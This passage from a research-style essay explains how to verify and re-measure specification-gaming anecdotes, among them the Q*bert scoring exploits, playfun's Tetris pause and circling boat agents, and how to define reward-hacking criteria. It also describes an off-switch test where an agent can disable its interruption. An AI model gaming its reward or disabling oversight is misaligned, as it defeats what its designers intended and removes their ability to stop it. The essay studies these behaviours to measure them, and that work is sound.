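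Speedrunners test their logs on hardware with replay devices, which send the recorded button presses to an unmodified console. Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity* explains that this works only if the emulator copied the console very accurately. Even when the device keeps time with the console's clock, a small emulation error can cause a desync, according to a reply in *Making and Resyncing TASes for Console Playback*. The cause can be hard to find. Bigbass, who builds a replay device, says in *Console Verification R & D* that some NES games are much harder to get working than others.

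A successful replay on a console is therefore strong evidence that a trick comes from the game rather than the emulator, but a failed replay may only reflect a timing error. Emulator developers use the same test. NESdev's *Game Bugs* lists games that look wrong on real hardware, so that developers who see the same faults don't waste time looking for them in their own emulators.

### How evolution found the Q*bert exploits

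Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match a more elaborate one that OpenAI had applied to Atari games. The player was a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In each iteration, the program made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to every parameter, let each copy play one game, and ranked the copies by score. It combined the noise from the best 50 into the next network:

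θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀).

Here θₜ is the current set of parameters, εⱼ is the noise in the copy ranked j, and σ sets the size of that noise. The weight wⱼ is proportional to log 50.5 − log j, which gives the best copy about 8% of the total and the 50th about 0.02%. Only the ranking matters, so a copy that wins by a million points has no more influence than one that wins by ten. A single lucky encounter with a bug would move the network only slightly, so the bug probably had to come up repeatedly in later iterations before the network could exploit it.

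The network received the last four processed screen images and chose an action every fourth frame, always the one with the highest output. Games could last up to 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on each of eight games, using 400 processors for ten hours per run.

In Q*bert, the player changes the colour of a pyramid's cubes by hopping onto them while enemies chase the player. In one exploit, the agent waited until Coily, an enemy that looks like a purple spring, was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and died, which earned points, and the agent repeated this instead of finishing the level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought that the agent lost a life each time but scored enough to win it back.

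Players describe the trick differently. According to Atari Compendium, a reference site on Atari games, the game fails to take a life when Coily is close behind. The site credits Tom E. Swingle with a version in which the player jumps off to the right from the top cube, and says the agent jumped left from a cube just below. A player called FujiSkunk independently describes a similar trick in mckafka99's forum thread *qbert infinite points* (2018) and also says the death doesn't count. The players' explanation is more likely, since they know the trick from playing and their explanation doesn't require the points to add up to an extra life. An experimenter could settle this by watching the life counter in memory.

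In the other exploit, which made the news, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues evaluated each trained network over 30 games. Their three networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The first network's standard deviation was 433,050, larger than its average, because 22 of its 30 games ended with a low score and the other eight triggered the bug. If the 22 had scored nothing, the eight would have averaged about 987,000 points, which fits the reported "close to 1 million".

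Those eight games show how reliably one trained network exploited the bug, but only one of the three training runs found it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained three networks with their own version of OpenAI's algorithm. These averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300 points, so none of them seems to have found the bug. Three runs of each algorithm are too few to show that the simpler one is better at finding it. If each run of OpenAI's algorithm also had a one-in-three chance, all three would still miss the bug about 30% of the time.

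The evaluation games differed because the agent had to do nothing for a random number of steps, from 0 to 30, at the start. If nothing else was random, there were only 31 possible games, one for each delay. Several other networks each got the same score in all 30 Q*bert games, which suggests there was little other randomness. An experimenter with the original network could therefore play all 31 games once and list which delays trigger the bug, instead of estimating a rate from a sample.

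### Whether the bug is in the cartridge

Some players suspected a faulty emulator when the video appeared. One contributor to LS650's forum thread *ai beats qbert in all new way* (2018) asked whether the agent could really have triggered something no one else had ever seen. Another player tried to move after completing the level and couldn't.

About a month after news reports of the exploit, a player called gsampson35 said he had reproduced it on his own console, and later pointed to a video. He followed the agent's moves, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. Atari Compendium confirms that the pause is needed. Without it, the same moves made a red Coily appear and the next level began normally, both on a real cartridge and in Stella, an Atari emulator. People who copy an exploit's moves can easily get the timing wrong even when the order is right. An action log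 would avoid this problem.

The console video makes it very likely that the bug is in the game, not in the emulator. FujiSkunk and another player also remember seeing it on real consoles years earlier. Memories that surface after a famous video are weaker evidence, but FujiSkunk's is quite detailed. He recalls it happening when he moved the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, and he was fairly sure Coily had to be on the board.

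In 2020, a player called ChildOfCv proposed a cause that fits those details. The game keeps the timer for the end-of-level bonus at memory address $D0, right after a list of horizontal positions, one for each row of the pyramid in which an object can fall. If Coily makes an extra move as the level ends, he may land in a row that doesn't exist. The game would then repeatedly write his position over the timer, so the timer would never reach zero and the level would never end. ChildOfCv had not tested this, but it would be easy to test in an emulator that displays memory, because the value at $D0 should keep changing to Coily's horizontal position while the cubes blink.

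The BBC's _AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_ claimed that no human player was believed to have found either trick, although players already knew the Coily one. It also quoted Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, as saying that the behaviour didn't look right but that he didn't know the home version's code. He doubted that the arcade version would do the same. A rerun needs the Atari 2600 game image. The arcade game is a different program, so failing to reproduce the tricks on it would not be evidence against the anecdote.

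Chrabaszcz and colleagues published their code and videos of both exploits. A version of the code is in liorfuks's repository *meta_pop*, with instructions that specify version 0.9.1 of the Atari library and a script for running the network that found the bug. Following them, the user reruns the script until the bug appears. The instructions also repeat the count of 8 in 30 and link to a video of a failed attempt, but they don't mention an action log. If the saved network and the old library still work together, an experimenter could make a log by recording the button presses during a successful game. Anyone could then replay the exploit without the network.

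That log would settle the existence claim, but only retraining can test the frequency claim. There is no known published attempt to retrain the networks and count how many find the scoring bug. With the original set-up, each run uses 400 processors for ten hours, or 4,000 processor-hours, so twenty runs would take 80,000.

### The Brute and sticky actions

The agents played through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a research platform that contains a version of Stella. In its original form, the ALE always started a game in the same state, and the same actions almost always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of button presses, without reacting to the screen.

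Machado and colleagues demonstrate this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every action sequence it has tried in a tree, together with the rewards along the way. It follows the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to try each action only once at each point to learn that action's effect. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

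To stop this, Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the ALE. On every frame, there is a probability ς that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They recommend ς = 0.25. They then compared the Brute with DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that chooses its actions from the screen. These are the average scores with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
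|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score hardly changed. This is convincing evidence that sticky actions penalise memorised sequences much more than agents that can react.

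Sticky actions also break old action logs. A new action takes effect on time with probability 0.75 and k frames late with probability 0.25ᵏ × 0.75. (The formula in the paper has the two probabilities the wrong way round.) If an exploit needs ten action changes on exact frames, a replay has a 0.75¹⁰ chance, or about 6%, of getting them all right. With 20 changes, the chance is about 0.3%. A failed replay with sticky actions on is therefore no evidence that the exploit was false.

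Machado and colleagues objected to random delays at the start of a game, the method that Chrabaszcz and colleagues later used, because the game stays deterministic afterwards. They gave Q*bert as an example of a game where an agent can exploit bugs with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, and attributed the example to a researcher named Ziyu Wang. They wrote this about five months before *Back to Basics* appeared. They don't describe the bug, so it may have been either of the two exploits or another one.

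The Farama Foundation now maintains the ALE. In its Gymnasium interface, environments with names ending in "v5" use sticky actions with ς = 0.25 and a frame skip of four by default, while older ones ending in "NoFrameskip-v4" use neither. Someone who loads the default game in the current software will therefore get different conditions from those of 2018. For a replay, the experimenter should set ς to zero explicitly. To record a new exploit with sticky actions on, they should log the actions the emulator carried out, not the ones the agent chose, so that the log can be replayed later with sticky actions off.

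Retraining with sticky actions enabled would be a new experiment. A human player can trigger the scoring bug by pausing for a split second, so the timing probably doesn't have to be exact to the frame. A network that reacts to the screen might still learn to trigger it, perhaps more reliably than the original network, which failed to in 22 of 30 games.

### Learnfun, playfun and the Tetris pause

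The question of frequency is different for Murphy's two NES programs because neither uses a trained network. The first, learnfun, works out an objective from a recording of a person playing. The second, playfun, searches for inputs that do better on that objective.

Learnfun relies on the assumption that winning makes some values in memory go up. A single byte often isn't enough to show progress. In Super Mario Bros., the level number falls from 4 to 1 when the player moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1. Learnfun therefore compares several bytes in order, as people compare dates by year and then by month. World 2-1 ranks above 1-4 because the world number is compared first.

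To build such an ordering, learnfun compares the contents of memory at successive frames, starting with an empty list of locations. It repeatedly adds a randomly chosen location that doesn't make any frame rank below the one before it. Each new location must break at least one tie between neighbouring frames, which excludes bytes that never change. Learnfun stops when no location qualifies. It repeats this process many times, both for the whole recording and for smaller samples, because even a good player sometimes has to walk Mario backwards.

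Each ordering then gets a weight,

weight = V(last frame) − V(first frame),

where V ranks a frame's value among all the values that the ordering takes in the recording, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordering with a negative weight counts for nothing. Murphy's code had wrongly started the sum from zero instead of from the first frame's value, which rewarded orderings that began high and then fell. He noticed this only when he wrote the paper, and he says that the fix greatly improved the play. A rerun with an older copy of the code could therefore give quite different results.

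Playfun searches by saving the emulator's complete state and returning to it. It keeps 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, which it assembles mostly from ten-frame pieces of the human recording. It chooses each move as follows:

1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate move.
2. It restores the saved state, plays one candidate, and tries all 40 futures from there.
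3. It adds up the improvements in the objectives, ignoring futures that made things worse.
4. After testing every candidate, it commits to the one with the highest total.

It then discards the worst futures and replaces some of them with altered copies of the best.

In Tetris, playfun let the pieces pile up, then pressed Start just before the game would have ended and left it paused. The longest futures in its search reach 800 frames ahead, about 13 seconds, which is long enough to include the end of the game. When every way of continuing leads to a loss, playing on gains very little. Murphy observed that waiting often improves some objectives slightly, because frame counters and the music's position keep going up. If any such counter keeps running while Tetris is paused, pausing would raise the score slightly and beat the alternatives. The Start press could have come from the human recording,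 one of the random futures, or an alteration that swaps Start with Select. Murphy also mentions apparent pausing in Bubble Bobble, and suggests it happened because all the futures looked bad.

Anyone with Tetris can confirm in seconds that pausing postpones defeat. The anecdote's main claim is that Playfun's search selected the pause, and an action log can confirm that this happened once. Playfun saves the inputs it selects as a movie file for FCEUX, the emulator Murphy used, and he says his website offers the programs' output and source code. If the Tetris movie is among those files, it should still replay in a suitable version of FCEUX with the same game image.

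The code survives in several copies. glennimoss's *marionet* preserves the April 2013 version, including Murphy's modified FCEUX, so experimenters don't have to guess which emulator he used. *Learnfun & Playfun* (2013), which Murphy posted as Tom 7, has instructions from August 2013 and was last changed in 2015. The instructions in both copies are for 64-bit Windows 7 and call compiling the code "a nightmare". Other programmers have since adapted the code for Linux. Murphy gave up some compatibility to make saved states smaller, so old ones may not load in a newly compiled copy, and the movie files are a safer record. There is no known report of anyone running the code on a current system and reproducing the Tetris pause.

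Measuring how often playfun pauses would need only modest equipment. Murphy reports that emulating a frame takes about 0.5 milliseconds. If the futures average 425 frames, each decision requires 40 × 40 × 425 = 680,000 frames, or nearly six minutes on one processor. A three-minute game contains about 1,080 decisions and would take roughly four days. This estimate ignores Murphy's caching of earlier results and any gain from faster modern processors. An experimenter could run twenty games in parallel with different seeds and count those that end in a permanent pause, then run a second set with frame counters and the music's position left out of the objectives. If playfun paused less often in the second set, the small gains from those values would explain at least part of the behaviour.

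## Missing seeds, missing settings and changed software versions

Retraining an agent can produce different behaviour even if the game, emulator and code have all survived. Only one of the three original Q*bert runs found the scoring bug, although all three used the same code and settings.

### Random seeds

Training uses random numbers to set the neural network's initial weights, choose the agent's exploratory actions and, in many algorithms, pick which past experiences it learns from. Small early differences can grow because an agent's behaviour determines what it experiences next. A boat that happens to drift into a lagoon early in training collects rewards there and may return, while another boat may never find the lagoon.

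In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah using TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. They trained it ten times with the same settings, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much that a statistical test indicated that they came from different distributions (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that seeds alone can cause such a gap, but not how often they do.

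Riashat Islam and colleagues had already reported the same effect for TRPO and a second algorithm in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017). They also mention that several well-known codebases include a routine that searches for the best seed. If a published agent used a seed found this way, a rerun with an ordinary seed would tend to do worse.

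Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer point out in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) that every deep reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. If a behaviour arises in one run in ten, there is a 59% chance that five runs won't produce it.

Average scores can also hide a behaviour that occurred. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming. One algorithm averaged 107 on this task and TRPO averaged 214. These averages don't show how many of the swimmers curled up, so a published score is a poor substitute for a count, even when the code is public.

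### Parallel timing and rounding on GPUs

Seeds control only the choices made by a random-number generator. In A3C, the algorithm in OpenAI's starter agent for Universe, parallel copies of the agent each update a shared network as soon as they finish a batch of experience. If one copy runs slightly slower in a rerun, the updates arrive in a different order, and the copies then act on slightly different networks than in the first run. An experimenter could train with a single copy or make the copies take turns, but either would change the original algorithm.

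Graphics processors (GPUs) cause a similar problem because they add many numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order can vary between runs. The order can affect the sum because computers round the result of each operation. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Differences between runs are usually tiny, but if two actions have almost equal estimated values, a tiny difference can change which one the agent chooses, and so change its later experience.

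Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured such effects by first removing all of them. They trained DQN on the Atari game Breakout, giving each random process its own seeded generator and using deterministic GPU arithmetic. Five training runs of 20 million steps produced identical agents. They then restored one source of variation at a time, with five runs for each, and tested every agent in 100 games.

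| What differed between the five runs | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Sampling of past experience | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Sticky actions in the game | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Initial network weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

Five runs are too few to rank these sources of variation reliably. Nagarajan and colleagues found that initial weights caused more variation in the final agents than GPU arithmetic did, but only at the lenient 10% significance level. The GPU result still matters for reruns, because those five GPU runs used the same code, seeds and machine, yet produced agents with clearly different scores. The rounding differences began to change the agents' actions only after tens of thousands of steps.

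Deterministic arithmetic made results repeatable only on the same machine. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran the same deterministic program on two machines, each machine repeated its own result exactly, but the two learning curves differed. The machines had different GPUs, operating systems and library versions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible. According to *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Nvidia's neural-network library should give identical results on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units, but Nvidia doesn't guarantee this across architectures. The survey also warns that a library may call another library that needs its own seed.

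The percentages come from one algorithm, one game and 2018 software, and may be quite different for a current system. The distinction between existence and frequency claims applies whatever the percentages are. A deterministic program lets other people watch a reported behaviour arise step by step, which is excellent evidence that it happened. But five identical runs count as only one observation, so a frequency claim still requires different seeds.

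### Settings and code that the paper left out

Anecdotes rarely mention the size of the neural network, but it can determine whether an agent learns at all. When Henderson and colleagues trained agents on HalfCheetah with PPO, another common algorithm, the agents averaged 2,201 points with two layers of 64 units and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The same change made little difference to the original TRPO code, which averaged 1,939 with the small network and 1,791 with the large one. An experimenter therefore can't rely on results from one algorithm to judge whether a setting matters for another.

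Two programs that implement the same algorithm can also give different results. With the same settings, the original TRPO code averaged 1,939 on HalfCheetah, the version in a library called rllab averaged 834, and OpenAI's version averaged 205. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, OpenAI's version did best, averaging 2,828, against 2,674 for the original and 1,303 for rllab. Checking a reimplementation on one familiar task is useful, but it doesn't establish that it will behave like the old code on the task in the anecdote.

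*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares the effects of "code-level optimizations" in PPO and TRPO. These are details that appear only in the code or that papers mention as minor additions. They accounted for most of PPO's advantage in reward over TRPO, and Engstrom and colleagues conclude that they fundamentally change how the algorithms work. Knowing only that an agent was trained with PPO is therefore not enough to repeat its training.

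Some programs rescale or cap rewards to make learning more stable. This matters especially for specification gaming because it changes the objective the agent learns from. Suppose a racing game gives 1 point for each target and 100 points for finishing, but the training code caps every reward at 1. The agent then gets no more reward for finishing than for hitting one target, so it might circle to hit more targets instead of finishing. In a rerun without the cap, the agent might not circle, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the original report was false.

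Even released settings may not match the paper. In *A Partial Reproduction of A Guided Genetic Algorithm for Automated Crash Reproduction*, Oliver, Homer and colleagues (2021) reran EvoCrash, a tool that evolves short test programs to trigger known crashes in Java software. Its developers had written that the population started at 50 and grew in steps of 25. Many of the released settings started it at 80, a size that this procedure never reaches. Oliver and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice, first with the released settings and then with settings that followed the paper.

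The developers had classed one crash as a failure, although EvoCrash triggered it in 4 of their 50 runs. When Oliver and colleagues reran the tool, it triggered the crash in 1 of 50 runs with the released settings and 4 of 50 with the corrected ones. They counted any success as proof that the tool could trigger the crash. That is the right standard for showing that something is possible, and reporting the counts lets readers judge how often it happens. Running both sets of settings was also sensible, because the mismatch made it unclear which set had produced the published results.

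### Changed physics engines and libraries

An update to a physics engine can change a result even if the experimenter's code stays the same. A new release may calculate contacts differently, use another default time step, or fix the bug that an evolved creature exploited. In the hobby project with the pogo stick, one correction to how the top fell permanently eliminated the behaviour.

An experimenter can check for such changes before training anything by applying the same recorded sequence of forces to the same body in the old and new engines and comparing the movements. Rounding will eventually cause small differences, but a large difference at the first contact with the ground suggests that the physics has changed. If both engines still run, the experimenter can train with the same set of seeds in each and compare how often the behaviour appears.

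Neural network libraries also change. Nagarajan and colleagues chose PyTorch over TensorFlow partly because some versions of TensorFlow contained functions that gave varying results, and because they couldn't make its GPU training deterministic. Nvidia's library also performs some calculations differently from one version to the next.

The problem extends beyond learning agents. Nagarajan and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that FreeSurfer, a program that measures structures in brain scans, gave significantly different results depending on its version, the operating system and the workstation. A Docker container can preserve old libraries but not the GPU, so running it on newer hardware with the same seed may still produce a different agent.

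### Restarting evolution from saved points

Experimenters can also use a replay experiment to investigate when in a run of an evolutionary algorithm the reported behaviour became likely. They restart a recorded run from saved points, with a new seed each time, and count how often the behaviour recurs. Replaying an action log, by contrast, should give the same episode every time. Biologists developed replay experiments with bacteria, which they can freeze and later revive.

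In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved 1,000 separate populations of 500 programs for 200 generations, with the same settings but different random starting programs. The programs had a simple task, which was to label a whole number as small if it was below 1,000, large if it was above 2,000, and neither otherwise. Results varied widely despite the identical settings. In 529 populations, the best program never got beyond 75% of the training cases, and only three populations, or 0.3%, produced a complete solution. Those solutions were ordinary successes, not specification gaming, but the method would work equally well for a trick.

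They had saved little during the first runs, to limit storage. Because their program was repeatable, they could rerun the three successful populations with the original seeds and save every genome in every generation. They then restarted evolution 100 times from each generation until the one in which the solution had appeared, which was generation 75 in the first population, 120 in the second and 172 in the third, for a total of roughly 36,700 replays. Each replay continued to generation 200, so none had more total time than the original.

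In the first population, the share of successful replays jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39. The best score didn't change in that generation, so a researcher watching only the scores would have missed the jump. By generation 57, almost every replay succeeded, 18 generations before the original population found its solution. In the second population, success rose from 5% to 62% at generation 93, while the best score rose from 75% to 76%. In the third, the chance of success sometimes fell substantially, and the decisive change came around generation 170, just before the solution appeared.

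These results show how a failed rerun could mislead. Someone who repeated the experiment with 50 new populations would have an 86% chance of seeing no solution, even though the original report was true. Replays from generation 57 of the first population would produce the solution almost every time, confirming that the outcome was possible and that by then it depended little on luck. They would not measure the frequency from a random start, which was still 0.3%, so anyone who reports a replay rate should also state the starting generation.

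An experimenter studying creatures that fall over could use replays to find the generation when falling became the likely outcome, then restart from there with a corrected fitness function and count how many populations learned to walk. If few did, the bad objective had left them in a state that was hard to escape. Ferguson and Lalejini call restarts with deliberately altered conditions "engineered replays" and recommend comparing them with ordinary replays.

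An old experiment would need the following for a full replay:

- the program and its settings, including mutation rates and the method of choosing parents
- every genome in the population at the chosen generation
- the position of each individual, if individuals compete or breed with their neighbours
- any other conditions that affect selection, such as the state of a changing environment.

A replay doesn't need the original state of the random-number generator, because each replay deliberately uses a new seed. If the program is repeatable and its original seed survives, the experimenter can regenerate the missing populations. If only one genome survives, a replay can start from copies of it, but Ferguson and Lalejini warn that using a small sample instead of the whole population biases the results. Accounts of the classic cases usually describe the finished winner, which is of little use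 for finding out how the trick arose because the trick has already evolved by then.

Avida is a promising place to try a replay study of a specification-gaming anecdote, because researchers have already used it for several replay studies. In one of them, a single harmful mutation made a form of learning 64 percentage points more likely to evolve. The mutation occurred 26 steps before the learning appeared in the line of descent. Someone who rebuilt Ofria's filter could save populations as they evolved, then replay evolution from them to find out when they became likely to evade the filter.

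Restarting the Q*bert search would require less saved data than restarting most evolutionary experiments, because each iteration began from a single network. Saving that network at regular intervals would be enough to restart the search with the same settings. Restarting a DQN agent's training would require much more, including both of its networks, its current exploration rate and its store of up to a million past experiences.

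### Testing every plausible version

When a published description has gaps, the experimenter can write several versions and test them all. Radax and Rengs did this in *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009) with a model that Joshua Epstein published in 1998. Each agent lives on a 30 × 30 grid and either always cooperates or always defects. Agents move around, play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and accumulate payoffs. An agent dies if its total falls below zero and can reproduce if its total is high enough. Epstein found that cooperation can survive even though the agents have no memory and can't tell cooperators from defectors.

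Radax and Rengs's first version behaved much like the original, but its averages were significantly different. They went back to Epstein's description and listed seven choices that were unclear or that they wanted to check:

1. Does a dead agent leave the grid at once or at the end of the period?
2. Can an agent die during another agent's turn?
3. Does a parent give up the resources that its offspring starts with?
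4. Does a newborn start at age one or at a random age?
5. Do agents act one after another or all in step?
6. Which of two random-number generators does the program use?
7. Which of two methods shuffles the order of the agents?

With two options for each choice, there were 2⁷ = 128 versions. Radax and Rengs ran each version 30 times under each of two of Epstein's settings, for a total of 7,680 runs. They then compared the average numbers of cooperators and defectors after 500 periods with Epstein's published figures.

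One version matched under the first setting, in which agents never die of old age, but its agents acted simultaneously, and Epstein had stated that his acted one after another. Seven versions matched under the second setting, which limits how long agents live. No version matched under both. When Radax and Rengs later ran every version 200 times, none matched under the first setting and six matched under the second, including five of the original seven.

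They concluded that Epstein might have used a slightly different program for the first setting, though they couldn't rule out a mistake of their own. They reproduced his general finding much better than his exact numbers, since cooperation also survived in their model under a wide range of conditions. A similar result for a specification-gaming anecdote would support the claim that the behaviour is possible, but it wouldn't confirm the reported size or frequency.

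The method did uncover one undocumented choice, which was to give newborn agents a random age. Six of the original seven matches and all six of the later ones did this. Radax and Rengs had thought it an odd way to model birth, but Epstein later confirmed by email that he had done it for convenience in coding. In the tests, making agents act simultaneously instead of one after another changed the results significantly in all 64 comparisons under each setting. The choice of random-number generator made almost no difference.

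A match with the published results means only that the test didn't rule out the new version. Epstein published averages from 30 runs, so even with unlimited new runs, the test would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of the size Radax and Rengs were looking for. Most specification-gaming anecdotes describe a single episode and give no average, so a rerun has even less to match.

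The method can still show whether a gap in the description matters. For the bicycle, combining the two readings of the reward (per metre or per step) with two discount factors gives four versions. If the bicycle often circles in all four, the missing details hardly affect the claim. If it does so in only one, the claim depends on which version was originally used. The experimenter should choose between versions using some other published figure, such as the training time, before counting the circles, because choosing the version that produces circles would assume that the anecdote was true in order to confirm it.

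The number of versions doubles with each additional two-way choice, so ten choices would require 1,024 versions, each run with several seeds. Settings such as the learning rate can take many values, so the experimenter would have to select a few to test.

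## Turning an anecdote into a measurable criterion

Counting the runs in which a bicycle or a boat goes in circles requires a criterion, which is a rule, fixed before the runs, that lets anyone label each run yes or no from its records. "The agent went in circles instead of racing" is too vague to serve as one, though it is clear enough for a story. Two people watching the same twenty videos could disagree about a boat that circles twice and then continues the race, or one that circles for the whole run and scores badly.

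### The parts of a criterion

A criterion for specification gaming needs two measurements. The first is the score on the stated objective, as used in training. If the code capped rewards, this is the capped total, not the points on the screen. The second measures the intended result independently of that score, for example by recording how far the boat got along the course.

Each measurement needs a threshold. A run should count only if it combines a high score with a poor race result, because a high score alone may only mean that the agent raced well, and a poor result alone may only mean that it learned nothing. Taking both thresholds from an outside reference, such as human players, is safer than taking them from the runs under test, because an experimenter who has seen the results can nearly always find a threshold that gives the expected answer.

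The experimenter also has to choose what unit to count. Only one of the three Q*bert networks triggered the scoring bug, in eight of its 30 games. The rate is 1 in 3 if we count trained networks, but 8 in 90, or about 9%, if we count games. A claim about a training method needs the rate per network, because all 30 of a network's games come from the same training run. In an evolutionary experiment, the equivalent unit is a separately evolved population.

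Some runs will fall just short of the criterion. A boat might circle but score slightly less than a human player, or an agent might game the score in half its episodes. The experimenter should define these near misses in advance and report them separately, so that readers can see how much the rate depends on the thresholds.

### Hidden scores and formal definitions

Some test environments supply the second measurement, as the Boat Race gridworld does with its hidden score. Throughout *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the hidden score measures both task performance and safety. An agent that does nothing may therefore score lower than one that completes the task unsafely, so a low hidden score alone is not a sufficient criterion.

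*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes an environment resembling the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a box blocks the way to a goal. An agent that pushes the box straight down into a corner, where it stays stuck, gets a reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35. An agent that takes a slightly longer route and pushes the box sideways gets 43 on both. The damaging route therefore gets 2 more points of reward than the safe one, but its hidden score is 8 points lower.

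When every instance lowers the hidden score by the same amount, the gap between the two scores can be converted into a count. In one of their Sokoban tests, Çağatan and Zhao report an average reward of 32.32 and an average hidden score of 22.82 over five seeds. If a stuck box lowers the hidden score by 10 points and nothing else makes the scores differ, the gap of 9.5 means the box got stuck in about 95% of episodes.

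Comparing the reward with a hidden score doesn't help in every environment. In the off-switch environment, a tile may interrupt the agent on its way to the goal, and the agent can press a button to disable the interruption. The two scores are always equal there, so an experimenter has to record whether the agent pressed the button.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) its average total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if that set contains two policies π and π′ such that

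J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the first score and worsens the second. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the robot gets a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns the robot more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no switch from one set of rooms to another gives the robot more points and the owner fewer.

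The definition gives the right structure for a criterion, namely two measures that disagree about which of two policies is better. But it can't be the criterion itself, because it describes a pair of reward functions and doesn't identify which trained agents have gamed one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every policy that chooses its actions with some randomness, any two reward functions are hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies the same way. Almost any game score is therefore hackable in this sense, but they stress that this is far from a guarantee that an agent will hack it.

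They also call their definition arguably too strict. It treats the two functions symmetrically, so it counts policies that score terribly but produce a wonderful result, such as their example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Training is unlikely to find such policies. They suggest ignoring disagreements in which the true reward differs by less than a small amount ε, but an experimenter would have to choose ε.

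Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, get a threshold by comparing the agent with a reference policy. They require a proxy, the reward used in training, to be correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if

J_true(π_proxy) < J_true(π_ref),

where π_proxy is the best policy according to the proxy and π_ref is the reference. In a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow, they count a policy as reward hacking because its true reward is lower than typical human driving achieves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

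A reference policy suits the boat race well because OpenAI compared its agent with human players. The experimenter still has to decide what the designers wanted, how to measure it, and who or what provides the reference. There is no formula for these decisions, and an anecdote usually contains enough information only for the first.

### The boat race and its time limit

OpenAI stated that the intended goal was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, and that the objective was the game's score. The 20 percent figure is difficult to turn into a measurable criterion.

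Suppose that circling the lagoon earns r points per second and a finished race is worth S points in total. After T seconds of circling, the boat has rT points, so the loop beats the race when

T > S/r.

In the earlier invented example, with 1,000 points for a race and 8 points a second for the loop, the break-even time is 125 seconds. The loop's lead over the race is rT/S − 1, which equals 20 percent when T is 1.2 times S/r. If the boat needs d seconds to reach the lagoon and scores nothing on the way, the break-even time and the time needed for a 20 percent lead both increase by d.

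OpenAI did not publish r, S or T, but an experimenter who measures r, d and the average human score H can use d + 1.2H/r to calculate the time limit that would have produced OpenAI's figure. If that limit is shorter than a race, or is many hours long, the rerun probably differs from the original in some way.

This assumes that a boat stops earning once it finishes. If the software immediately started another race, a racing agent would earn S points every L seconds, the length of a race. Looping would then earn more in the long run only if r were greater than S/L, and a longer episode would not favor it much.

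OpenAI claimed that its agent averaged 1.2H, where H is the average human score, and that this was more than any normal completion of the course could earn. If both claims are true, the best possible normal race scores less than 1.2H. People could check this by playing the game, without training an agent.

For a re-measurement, the experimenter could set a time limit within which most human players finish and label an episode as gaming if both of these are true at the end:

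- the boat's score is at least the median score of human players who finished, under the same time limit and with the same controls
- the boat has not crossed the finish line.

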